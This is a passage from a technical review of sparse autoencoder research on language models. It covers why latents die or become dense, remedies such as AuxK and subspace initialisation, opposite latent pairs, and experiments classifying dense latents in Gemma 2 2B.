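$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \,\lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{e}} = \sum_{i \in D} z_i \mathbf{d}_i ,$$

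where $D$ is the set of selected dead latents. They typically select 512 and set $\alpha = 1/32$. The auxiliary loss, often called AuxK, adds about 10% to the cost of training, and the results are not very sensitive to either setting. A latent that starts firing again on ordinary tokens leaves the dead set and trains like any other.

OpenAI's largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4, used AuxK and the matched initialisation, but 7% of its latents (about 1.1 million) were dead. In smaller SAEs, AuxK revived almost all dead latents by the end of training.

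More recent work also reports few dead latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a version of AuxK that selects 256 dead latents and treats the SAE error as a fixed target, so the extra loss does not directly change the live latents. At most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies SAEs to text-embedding models rather than the residual stream. With 64 active latents per input, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from 29.4% to 0.4% on average, though results varied widely between training runs.

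AuxK also passes encoder outputs through a ReLU, so it gives no gradient to a latent whose output is negative on every token. It directly helps only latents whose output is positive on some tokens but never reaches the top $k$.

### Anthropic's penalty on inactive latents

The small penalty on inactive latents in Anthropic's January 2025 JumpReLU recipe also reaches latents with negative outputs. It has the form

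$$\lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - \pi_i)\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2 ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the latent's threshold. The penalty grows with the distance between the encoder output and the threshold. Its gradient doesn't fade with that distance, so a latent far below its threshold receives as strong a push as one just below it.

The penalty also acts on healthy latents whenever they are inactive, which is most of the time. Anthropic uses a very small coefficient so that the penalty doesn't make these latents fire on unrelated tokens. Anthropic also sets the encoder biases so that all latents fire about equally often at the start of training. It is unclear how many latents the penalty keeps alive by itself.

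### Can the mean activation kill latents before training?

Simon and colleagues argue that many latents are dead before the first training step, because of the shape of the activations. If all biases start at zero, latent $i$ with encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ has the output

$$\pi_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every token. If the mean is large compared with the variation around it, a latent that points away from the mean is always negative, and one that points towards it is always positive.

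They measure this with the ratio $r = \lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert / \lVert \boldsymbol{\sigma} \rVert$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. With random encoder vectors and roughly Gaussian variation, the share of latents that are negative on all of $N$ tokens is

$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{r}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

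where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $N = 100{,}000$, $C$ is about 4.26. The formula gives almost no dead latents at $r = 1$, 20% at $r = 5$ and 39% at $r = 15$. The share can't exceed 50%, because half of all random vectors point towards the mean.

The share of dead latents is even higher in a TopK SAE, because latents compete for $k$ places and those that point most strongly towards the mean take nearly all of them. With 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, the formula for TopK predicts that 98% are dead at a ratio of $r = 15$. Simon and colleagues found about 98% dead at initialisation in one layer each of the protein models AlphaFold3 and ESM3, both with a ratio of about 15. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of dead latents in TopK SAEs at initialisation.

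Training can repair this only slowly. A latent that is always negative revives when the decoder bias learns the mean, and when Simon and colleagues froze that bias, such latents never revived. In artificial data with a ratio of 20, the bias had moved only about 90% of the way to the mean after 2 million steps. Live latents learn to reconstruct the mean much faster than the bias does, which removes much of the error that would otherwise train the bias.

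AuxK did not speed up the bias, but it kept more latents alive at moderate ratios by preventing some from dropping below zero while the live latents weakened.

A simpler solution is to start the decoder bias at the centre of the activations. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, 25% with AuxK and almost none with a centred bias. Simon and colleagues recommend using the geometric median as the centre, because a few tokens with very large activations can distort the mean. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, subtracting the mean raised the share of latents dead at initialisation from 55% to 89%, while subtracting the geometric median reduced it to zero.

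This account explains dead latents better in protein and vision models than in the language models SAE researchers usually study. GPT-2 has a ratio below 1, and centring hardly changed the results for GPT-2 or Pythia. Gao and colleagues start the decoder bias at the geometric median, so an uncentred mean is unlikely to explain their 90% dead latents. An uncentred mean might contribute to the dead latents in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, because Wang and colleagues start their biases at zero, but Simon and colleagues did not test any Llama models.

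### Starting latents in the active subspace

Wang and colleagues attribute dead latents to a different property of the activations. Attention outputs vary mostly within a limited set of directions, so many randomly initialised latents point in directions where the activations vary little. They measure this with the effective rank, which is high when variation is spread evenly over many directions and low when a few dominate. The effective rank is about 60% of the number of dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for the residual stream. In the Llama Scope SAEs, sites with a lower effective rank had more dead latents.

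Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, consists of three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from a sample of activations and find the directions with the most variance.
2. Project the random decoder vectors onto the top 768 of these directions, out of 4,096.
3. Set the encoder matrix to the transpose of the decoder matrix.

In SAEs with about 1 million latents trained on the attention outputs of layer 15, subspace initialisation and SparseAdam together reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. At that width, subspace initialisation alone left more dead latents than AuxK did.

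The method brought minimal gains on the residual stream after the same layer. Effective rank also doesn't explain why the share of dead latents varies so much between residual-stream layers. The effective rank is similar at layers 7, 15 and 23 (3,664, 3,611 and 3,634), but the dead shares are 6.7%, 45.7% and 0.3% at an L0 of 32 and a width of 32,768.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether a low effective rank causes latents to die, but Simon and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. In the genomic model Evo1, four directions contain 99% of the activation variance, and 73% of latents were dead at initialisation even after centring. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance eliminated these deaths.

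### What do dead latents cost?

Dead latents waste computation, because the encoder still calculates an output for every latent on every token. They also worsen reconstruction, though perhaps by less than their number suggests. Wang and colleagues compared three methods on attention outputs, using SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50.

| Method | Dead latents | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
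| TopK alone | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| TopK with AuxK | 55 | 0.322 |
| TopK with subspace initialisation | 4 | 0.317 |

AuxK almost doubled the number of live latents but lowered the error by only about 3%. Subspace initialisation lowered the error by 5% with nearly the same number of live latents. AuxK also had higher error than subspace initialisation in larger SAEs, despite having fewer dead latents. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the latents AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction.

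Average error can hide the loss of rare features, because a feature that occurs once in a million tokens hardly affects it. Simon and colleagues instead counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent in ESM3. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents covered 100 concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 covered only 73, so the extra width did not make up for the dead latents. However, centring may also have improved the latents that would have survived without it, so dead latents may not explain the whole difference.

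### Are revived latents interpretable?

Wang and colleagues rated 50 random live latents from an ordinary TopK SAE and 50 from an SAE with subspace initialisation, without knowing which SAE each came from. On a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions), the average was 3.52 for the ordinary SAE and 3.54 for the one with subspace initialisation. The SAE with subspace initialisation had far more live latents, so the additional ones were probably about as interpretable as the rest.

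This result covers attention outputs and latents that mostly never died, so it provides little evidence about latents that AuxK revives partway through training. Those could be less interpretable, given how little they improve reconstruction. To test this directly, one could record which latents in a residual-stream SAE died and recovered, and rate their interpretability separately.

### Dead latents and very rare ones

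A latent counted as dead may just fire very rarely, especially if the window is short. Simon and colleagues use a window of 256,000 tokens during training, and a latent that fires on one in a million tokens will usually not fire in that window. Over 10 million tokens it would almost certainly fire if its firings were independent, but they cluster within documents. A latent for a rare language, for instance, may fire hundreds of times in one text and then not again for millions of tokens.

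Very low density doesn't indicate a useful rare feature either. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that the uninterpretable latents in Bricken and colleagues' ultralow density cluster never learned a useful decoder direction. Whenever one of them fired, training pushed its activation down, as in the L1 calculation above, but not far enough to stop it firing altogether.

Gao and colleagues saw no separate low-density peak in their TopK SAEs on the residual stream. AuxK may be part of the reason, because any latent that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens starts to receive auxiliary updates. Those updates could also pull a latent away from a real feature that appears less than once every 10 million tokens.

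Latents can still count as dead when an SAE is trained with the AuxK auxiliary loss. In *SynthSAEBench*, this happened to many latents at an L0 of 15, especially in Matryoshka SAEs. They still fired occasionally, but at intervals much longer than the window for counting a latent as dead. The paper suggests that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima, since the data came from known features and the same designs had fewer such latents at higher L0.

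## What do dense latents look like, and why do they come in opposite pairs?

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE uses two latents to represent a quantity that varies both above and below a typical value. The dense latents of SAEs trained with different random seeds span the same subspace, but the individual latents differ, so a single dense latent may not be meaningful on its own.

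### The densest latents in GPT-2 Small

Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents in several SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The SAEs differed in width and other settings, but the same few latents kept reappearing.

The two densest latents track a token's position in the 64-token context used in these experiments. One fires more strongly the later a token comes, and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other fires more strongly on earlier tokens, except the first, and is active on about 35%. Both seem to lack weak activations, probably because TopK removes them.

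The third densest is a first-token latent, active on about 30% of tokens. First tokens are 1 in 64 tokens (1.6%), so about 95% of its activations occur elsewhere. Its activation is typically between 14.6 and 14.8 on first tokens, but much weaker and without a clear pattern on other tokens. Gao and colleagues suspect that these weak activations are interference from tokens that overlap slightly with the first-token direction. If so, the latent is active far more often than the feature occurs.

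A fourth latent is active on about 20% of tokens and responds most strongly to repetition, such as series of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves. Randomly chosen examples of its activations usually look unrelated to repetition.

Gao and colleagues often found two latents among the ten densest whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity close to −1. The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have such a partner, and the less dense latent in each pair never had a recognisable meaning. They conjectured that these less dense latents result from an optimisation failure and cancel spurious activations of the denser ones.

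### Measuring how opposite two latents are

Sun and colleagues give each latent an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \; \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of latent $i$. The score is close to 1 if some other latent detects the opposite direction and also adds the opposite direction to the reconstruction.

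Identifying such a pair requires comparing encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors, because two latents with opposite decoder vectors but similar encoder vectors would fire on the same tokens and cancel each other out. The product of their encoder and decoder similarities is negative, so they don't raise the score. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found that scores near 1 came only from opposite vectors.

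A score of 0.9 requires both cosine similarities to be −0.9 or lower, whereas the product for two latents with random directions in Gemma 2 2B would typically be about 0.0004 in magnitude.

The score rises with activation density, and most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. Sun and colleagues first found this in a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, then saw the same trend in three other SAEs:

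- a TopK SAE on layer 11 of GPT-2 Small
- a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B
- a JumpReLU SAE on layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B.

The pattern is therefore not specific to one model or one way of enforcing sparsity. It is less regular among moderately dense latents. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, for example, latents that promote words with a particular first letter have a wide range of scores.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), reports that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. This is evidence against the cancellation conjecture, because one latent can cancel another only if both fire at once. Gao and colleagues did not report whether the pairs in their SAEs fire together, so cancellation might still occur there. Another workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (2025), instead describes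 the two latents as jointly reconstructing one direction in the residual stream.

### Why one direction needs two latents

As an illustration, suppose activations vary along a direction $\mathbf{d}$ by an amount $s$ that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. A single latent with decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$ and no offset can represent only positive values of $s$.

An SAE can represent the negative values in two ways. It can add a second latent with decoder vector $-\mathbf{d}$, so that one latent fires when $s$ is positive and the other when it is negative. The sum of their activations is $|s|$, which averages

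$$\mathbb{E}\,|s| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma .$$

It can instead use one latent with activation $s + 3\sigma$, which is almost always positive, and have the decoder bias subtract $3\sigma\,\mathbf{d}$. The penalty applies to the larger activation but not to the bias.

| Representation | Average L1 sum | Tokens it can't represent |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 0.80σ | None |
| One latent with an offset of 3σ | 3.00σ | 0.1% |
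| One latent with an offset of 1σ | 1.08σ | 16% |

The pair has the lowest L1 penalty and represents every value. Even with an offset of only $1\sigma$, the single latent has a higher penalty than the pair, and it does not represent the lowest 16% of values.

The decoder bias can also move the point at which the two latents divide the axis. If they divide it at $c$, the average L1 sum is $\mathbb{E}\,|s - c|$, which is smallest when $c$ is the median of $s$. This explains why rare features don't need pairs. A feature that is absent from most tokens has a median of zero, which is also its lowest value, so a latent for values below the median would never fire. A quantity that takes many values, such as position in the context, has tokens on both sides of its median, so both latents fire.

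By this reasoning, if a yes-or-no property is present on 80% of tokens, its median value is "present", so the sparsest solution is to include the property in the decoder bias and use a latent to subtract it on the other 20%. That latent would mark the absence of a common property, which is hard to recognise from examples. The same problem may explain why Gao and colleagues could not interpret the less dense latent in each pair. The opposite of a repetition latent, for instance, might fire on text slightly less repetitive than usual.

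*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) solves a one-dimensional model of this kind exactly and attributes dense pairs to the training objective. It also derives a condition that every optimal L1 dictionary must meet. For a dictionary of one exactly opposite pair, the condition requires each latent to reach at least twice its mean activation on some tokens while the other is off. In the example above, each latent does this on 21% of tokens, so the pair easily meets the condition.

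### Pairs without an L1 penalty

The L1 calculation can't explain the pairs that Sun and colleagues found, because the SAEs they studied used TopK or JumpReLU with an L0 penalty. An activation of $3\sigma$ adds as much to L0 as one of $0.1\sigma$. A single latent that always fires adds 1 to L0, and so does a pair in which exactly one latent fires on every token.

A pair still has an advantage under L0, because both latents can stay off when $s$ is close to zero. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, both stay off when $s$ is within 0.5 of zero, which happens on 38% of tokens. The average loss is about 0.19 for the pair and 0.24 for the best single latent. The advantage under L0 is small for strong components. With $\sigma = 5$, $s$ is rarely that close to zero, and the pair's loss is only about 5% lower.

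Opposite pairs may also arise because gradient descent reaches them first and then tends to stay there. A latent usually starts with its encoder and decoder vectors aligned and its encoder bias near zero, so it fires on one side of the axis. Adding a latent on the other side immediately reduces the reconstruction error. Replacing the pair with one latent that always fires would require large, coordinated shifts in the encoder and decoder biases. If only the encoder bias increased, the latent would overshoot on every token where it was already accurate.

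A pair of opposite latents that each fire on 40% of tokens is more likely to represent a single quantity than two unrelated features that the language model stores in opposite directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* found unrelated features stored this way only when they were seldom present. When features were often present, the toy network left out the less important ones.

An SAE that allows negative activations could represent an opposite pair with one latent. *AbsTopK*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces one that keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, and argues that ordinary SAEs split opposing concepts such as male and female into separate, redundant latents. If requiring nonnegative activations causes dense pairs, the pairs should disappear in this design.

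### The same subspace, but different latents

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* compared the dense latents of SAEs trained with different random seeds. The subspace they span, meaning all the directions that can be built by combining them, was consistent between seeds, even though the individual latents were not.

A sparsity penalty does little to determine the directions of dense latents within their subspace. Suppose two independent quantities are normally distributed across tokens, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two opposite pairs of latents can represent them along any two perpendicular axes, and the average L1 sum is $1.60\,\sigma$ for every choice of axes. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the axes that the language model uses.

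For sparse features, the choice of axes matters much more. If two features of size 1 never occur together, giving each its own latent makes the L1 sum 1 whenever either is present. With axes halfway between the features, two latents would be active and the sum would be 1.41.

The penalty can still identify a dense direction that varies much more than the others. If one of the two quantities has twice the standard deviation of the other, using axes halfway between them raises the L1 sum by 5%. If it has five times the standard deviation, the increase is 20%. This might explain why Gao and colleagues kept finding the same position latents in GPT-2 Small. But they matched latents by what the latents responded to, and two latents can respond to the same property without pointing in exactly the same direction.

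A dense latent that seems meaningless may mix several interpretable properties. If it combines position in the context with how repetitive the text is, the tokens that activate it most strongly will include late tokens, tokens in repetitive text, and tokens that are both. A researcher looking for one explanation may find none, even though the subspace spanned by the dense latents has a clean direction for each property. Researchers can instead analyse the dense latents together and search that subspace for the direction that best predicts a known property. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the model's dense features without aligning with them.

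Ordinary latents also vary between seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them across seeds. Those SAEs were trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, not the residual stream.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a similar pattern across several models and types of SAE. The latents that differed from seed to seed were concentrated in subspaces that recurred. Most of these latents responded to rare surface forms of text, and individually they contributed little to reconstruction or the model's predictions. The directions of dense latents are ambiguous in the same way, but rarity is not the cause.

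### Alignment with the main direction of variance

The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Since an SAE is trained to reduce squared error, one might expect its dense latents to align with the top few components.

SAEs learn many dense latents when $k$, the number of latents they can activate per token, is almost as large as the number of dimensions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found many dense latents starting at around $k = 256$ and especially at $k = 512$. The latents in these SAEs were noticeably harder to interpret.

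In much sparser SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues consistently found an opposite pair of dense latents with a cosine similarity above 0.75 to the first principal component. The other dense latents had little of their length in even the first five components combined. These results support the earlier claim in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance, but mainly for one pair.

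The pair of latents aligned with the first principal component generally had no obvious meaning. At layer 12, changing the SAE's L0 or width neither removed such latents nor added many more. This fits the idea that an SAE can easily identify a single direction with unusually high variance.

### Alignment with the decoder bias

Some dense latents also have decoder vectors that are nearly parallel to the SAE's decoder bias. Sun and colleagues found a group of these latents when they combined the SAEs from all layers of Gemma 2 2B. The workshop paper on high-frequency latents reports that no other latents are as similar to the bias.

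One possible explanation is that some tokens contain more of the shared component that the bias represents than others do, and an opposite pair along the bias could add to it or subtract from it. Another is that a latent may represent part of that component in place of the bias. Simon and colleagues found that live latents learn to reconstruct the mean activation faster than the bias does, and some of them might still be reconstructing it after training.

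The first explanation predicts pairs of latents that each fire on no more than about half of tokens, while the second predicts latents that point in the same direction as the mean and fire on nearly every token. Sun and colleagues plot the absolute cosine similarity, which is the same whether a latent points with the bias or against it, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from their plot alone.

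### How dense latents change from layer to layer

Sun and colleagues counted dense latents in one Gemma Scope SAE for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, from layer 0 to layer 25. Each SAE has 16,384 latents.

| Layers | Share of latents that are dense |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Brief spikes at density cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.1, but not at 0.2 or 0.3 |
| 5–23 | Stable at all four cut-offs |
| 24–25 | Rises |

They attribute the early spikes to variation in SAE training rather than to real differences between layers. The rise at the end coincides with the appearance of latents that help control the model's output. According to their figures, layer 25 has slightly more than 100 latents with a density above 0.1. These make up less than 1% of the SAE's width but account for more than 10 active latents per token. If most of them form pairs, they span far fewer than 100 separate directions.

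To compare dense directions across layers, Sun and colleagues took all latents with a density above 0.2 in each layer and measured the angles between the subspaces these latents span. An angle of 0° means two subspaces share a direction, and 90° means they are orthogonal. They summarized each pair of layers by the median angle.

Layers 0 to 4 shared one dense subspace, and layers 10 to 22 shared another. The last few layers differed sharply from the earlier ones. A direction in the residual stream can persist through many layers unless a later layer overwrites it.

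Subspaces spanned by 100 randomly chosen sparse latents per layer had median angles near 90°. This confirms that the overlap between dense subspaces is not due to chance, but not that dense directions persist across more layers than sparse ones. Even if every sparse latent had an exact counterpart in the next layer, two random samples of 100 out of 16,384 would usually share at most one. A fairer comparison would match each sparse latent with its closest counterpart in the other layer.

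The layer-by-layer counts also come from SAEs with different L0 values, which could affect how many dense latents each one has. Training several SAEs per layer at the same L0 would show how much of the variation comes from the language model.

### Dense features without opposite partners

In April 2025, Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic examined the ten densest features of a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder is related to an SAE, but it reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts what the MLPs in that layer and later ones add to it. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten features, many of which concern tokenization or grammar.

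These features did not form opposite pairs. Chen and Batson joined each feature's decoder vectors for all layers into one vector and compared these vectors across features. Features for content words, newlines and commas had cosine similarities of about 0.5. The two features with nearly opposite meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for possible ends of sentences or clauses, had a similarity of only −0.14.

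The difference comes from what the two networks have to reconstruct. If activations vary along an axis, an SAE has to reproduce values on both sides of it, while a transcoder has to reproduce their effect on the MLPs. Suppose an MLP adds a vector to the stream when $s$ is high and does nothing when it is low. An SAE would need two latents to represent $s$, but a transcoder would need only one feature. If low values also have an effect, the transcoder needs a second feature, but that effect may point in any direction. Two features would also need opposite effects across all the layers they write to in order to be antipodal by Chen and Batson's measure.

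## Are dense latents training artefacts or signals in the model?

Dense latents largely reflect the language model's own activations, which vary along certain directions on a large share of tokens. When researchers removed those directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned virtually no dense latents. But researchers have identified a function for fewer than half of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, and some of the others may combine many sparse features.

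### Noise or dense structure?

Dense latents may be artefacts of training that correspond to nothing in the model. Gao and colleagues conjectured this about the less dense latent in each opposite pair, which they thought might cancel spurious activations in its partner. They didn't extend the conjecture to all dense latents, since they could interpret several of the densest ones. Anthropic's interpretability team used to be more sceptical and often assumed that features active on many tokens were noise or background activity.

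Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat dense latents as a weakness that standard evaluations miss. Researchers usually average the scores of a random sample of latents, which contains few dense ones, so the team explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

The other explanation is that some information matters on almost every token, so the model keeps it in a fixed direction and the SAE has to reproduce it. For example, a model has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict a full stop. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a 2025 post about penalising frequent latents, objected that dense latents might be the axes of a dense subspace. In that case, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's features. The team behind the post agreed that this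 was plausible.

Both explanations can be partly right. A direction may be dense because of the model, while the SAE's training determines how many latents represent it and exactly where they point.

Whether people can interpret a dense latent is weak evidence of whether it is a signal or an artefact. A latent may look like noise because nobody has thought of the right description. Automated methods can also make dense latents look more interpretable than they are. In GPT-2 Small SAEs with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$, Gao and colleagues found latents easy to explain with simple token patterns because many of them fired so often.

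### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested the two explanations without having to interpret any latents:

1. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using 1 billion tokens of web text.
2. They measured each latent's density on 100 million tokens from a different collection of web text, and took the subspace spanned by all latents with a density above 0.1.
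3. They removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained.
4. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE.

They did this at widths of 16,384 and 32,768. If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, removing it means replacing each activation $\mathbf{x}$ with

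$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - QQ^{\top}\mathbf{x} .$$

The new activations have no component in the subspace and are otherwise unchanged.

If the training procedure created dense latents regardless of the data, the second SAE should have learned about as many as the first. It learned far fewer at both widths, which Sun and colleagues summarise as virtually none. The control SAE still had many. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the earlier workshop paper, reports the same outcome, but it comes from the same research project, so it isn't an independent replication.

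The result is more informative because the SAE uses TopK. Removing part of the activation doesn't change $k$, so sparser latents must have taken the dense latents' places among the $k$ active latents, even though the training procedure allowed new dense latents to take them.

Sun and colleagues also counted dense latents during training. The number levelled off within about 100,000 steps in every SAE in the experiment, so dense latents are unlikely to result from incomplete training. But they could still be an artefact that forms early and persists, because gradient descent can settle into a poor solution.

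### Does the control remove as much variance?

The control removes the same number of latents, but not the same amount of variance. If a latent fires with size $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, its contribution has variance $p(1-p)a^2$. At equal size, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens contributes 70 times as much variance as one that fires on 0.3%. The sparser latent would have to fire more than eight times as strongly to contribute as much.

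The sparse-latent control probably removed more dimensions than the dense-latent experiment, but it may have removed much less variance. If 100 dense latents form 50 pairs pointing in opposite directions, they span only about 50 dimensions, while 100 sparse latents would usually span about 100.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component contains 78% of the activation variance in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. A pair of dense latents has a cosine similarity above 0.75 to that component, so removing the pair's direction would remove at least $0.75^2 \times 78\%$, or 44%, of the layer's variance.

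The figure could be much lower at layer 25, the model's last. In Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component accounts for much less of the variance at the final layer than at the middle layers. The two ablations may therefore have been less unequal than Delisle and Tan's figure suggests.

SAEs may still learn dense latents wherever a few directions contain a lot of variance, whatever those directions mean. If so, removing those directions would eliminate the dense latents even if the model had no dense features. Variance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most dense latents lie largely outside the top five principal components. A control that removed equal variance would test this more directly.

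### Can one late layer stand for the others?

Layer 25 is an unusual layer for the experiment because it has more dense latents than the middle layers, and they span a different subspace. In the Gemma Scope SAE for that layer, about 40% of dense latents align with directions that have almost no direct effect on the model's predictions, and another 20% promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. Up to 60% of the dense latents may therefore belong to classes associated with the model's output.

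In earlier layers, dense latents track properties such as position, parts of speech and the current topic. Removing their subspace might have the same effect there as at layer 25, but the layer 25 result doesn't establish this. The evidence for the earlier layers comes mainly from tests of what individual latents do.

### Six classes of dense latents

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes. These are JumpReLU SAEs, so their latents are different from those in the ablation experiment.

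| Class | Test | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from a text boundary | Above 0.4 in magnitude |
| Context-binding | Share of changes under steering that go in the intended direction | Above 0.75 |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder vector's length in 10 directions with little effect on the output | Above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Tokens with the same first character among the 100 that the latent most promotes or suppresses | At least 90 |
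| Meaningful-word | How well word type predicts whether the latent fires (AUC) | Above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | Cosine similarity to the first principal component | Above 0.75 |

Some tests show only that a latent's direction correlates with a property of the text, while others provide much stronger evidence by changing the model's activations and measuring the effect.

### Position latents

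Sun and colleagues projected residual-stream activations onto each dense latent's decoder vector and compared the result with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the beginning of the text. They used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole context occur throughout the model.

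This tests the direction because it uses projections instead of latent activations. A projection can be computed on every token, including those where the latent is below its threshold.

Distance from a newline is only a rough measure of position in a paragraph. When the team added artificial newlines to a text, a paragraph-tracking latent at layer 5 did not respond to them, so it seems to respond to real paragraph breaks. Sentence and paragraph position are harder to separate. Full stops and newlines often occur together, so a latent that correlates with one position usually correlates with the other.

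A rank correlation of 0.4 is modest, but the classified latents are clearly distinct from the rest. Gao and colleagues also found dense latents for context position in GPT-2 Small, a different model with a different type of SAE. That makes position the best-replicated interpretation of dense latents, though neither group tested whether the models use these directions to make predictions.

### Meaningful-word latents

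Some dense latents in early layers fire mainly on nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Sun and colleagues call these "meaningful words", as opposed to function words such as "the" and "in". They recorded activations on about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English text with each word labelled by part of speech.

For each latent, they used AUC to measure how well the word's type predicts whether the latent fires. An AUC of 0.5 means the predictor is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. With only two word types, AUC is the average of the share of the latent's active tokens that are meaningful words and the share of its inactive tokens that are not. Many dense latents in early layers reached about 0.8. If the two shares are equal, an AUC of 0.8 means that one in five active tokens is not a meaningful word.

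The team chose this broad category after narrower ones, such as verbs, predicted firing less well. Choosing it this way makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, so a test on new text would be useful.

These latents also account for most of the brief spikes in the number of dense latents between layers 0 and 4. Sun and colleagues attribute the spikes to variation in SAE training. A latent can therefore track a real property of language even if variation in training determines whether its density is just above or just below 10%.

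### Context-binding latents

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from one text to the next. In one text, a pair at layer 12 seems to distinguish facts about a casino from the casino's search for a buyer. In another, it seems to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers, which track whichever idea is currently active instead of representing a fixed concept.

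They tested this by steering, which means changing the model's activations while it generates text. For each opposite pair, they proceeded as follows:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the passages of at least five tokens on which each latent fired.
2. They let the model continue the text without steering.
3. They generated two more continuations, one steered towards each latent. To do this, they removed the pair's subspace from the activation and then added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text.
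4. They asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's passages, closer to the second's, or unclear.

A steered continuation counts as a flip if its verdict differs from the unsteered one's. In one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of flips went in the intended direction, and in one pair at layer 12, 76.5% of them did. If steering only added random variation, about half would go each way. Each plotted pair had at least 40 flips, so chance is unlikely to produce results this far above half in any given pair. However, these are among the best of many pairs.

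For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it saw example passages from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts. The latents' influence therefore seems specific to each text.

But a latent with a fixed, abstract meaning could produce the same pattern. Suppose one latent in a pair represents the main subject of a passage and the other represents background detail. Steering towards the first would bring back the casino in one text and healthcare in another, and passages about healthcare wouldn't help anyone judge a continuation about a casino. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily rule this out. The experiment is good evidence that these directions affect what the model writes, but weaker evidence that they bind to different concepts in different texts.

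### Nullspace latents and the model's confidence

After the last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by its unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Some directions in the stream, together called the matrix's quasi-nullspace, have almost no effect on these scores. A substantial part of the stream's norm lies in these directions, so an SAE has to reconstruct that part even though it contributes little directly to the prediction.

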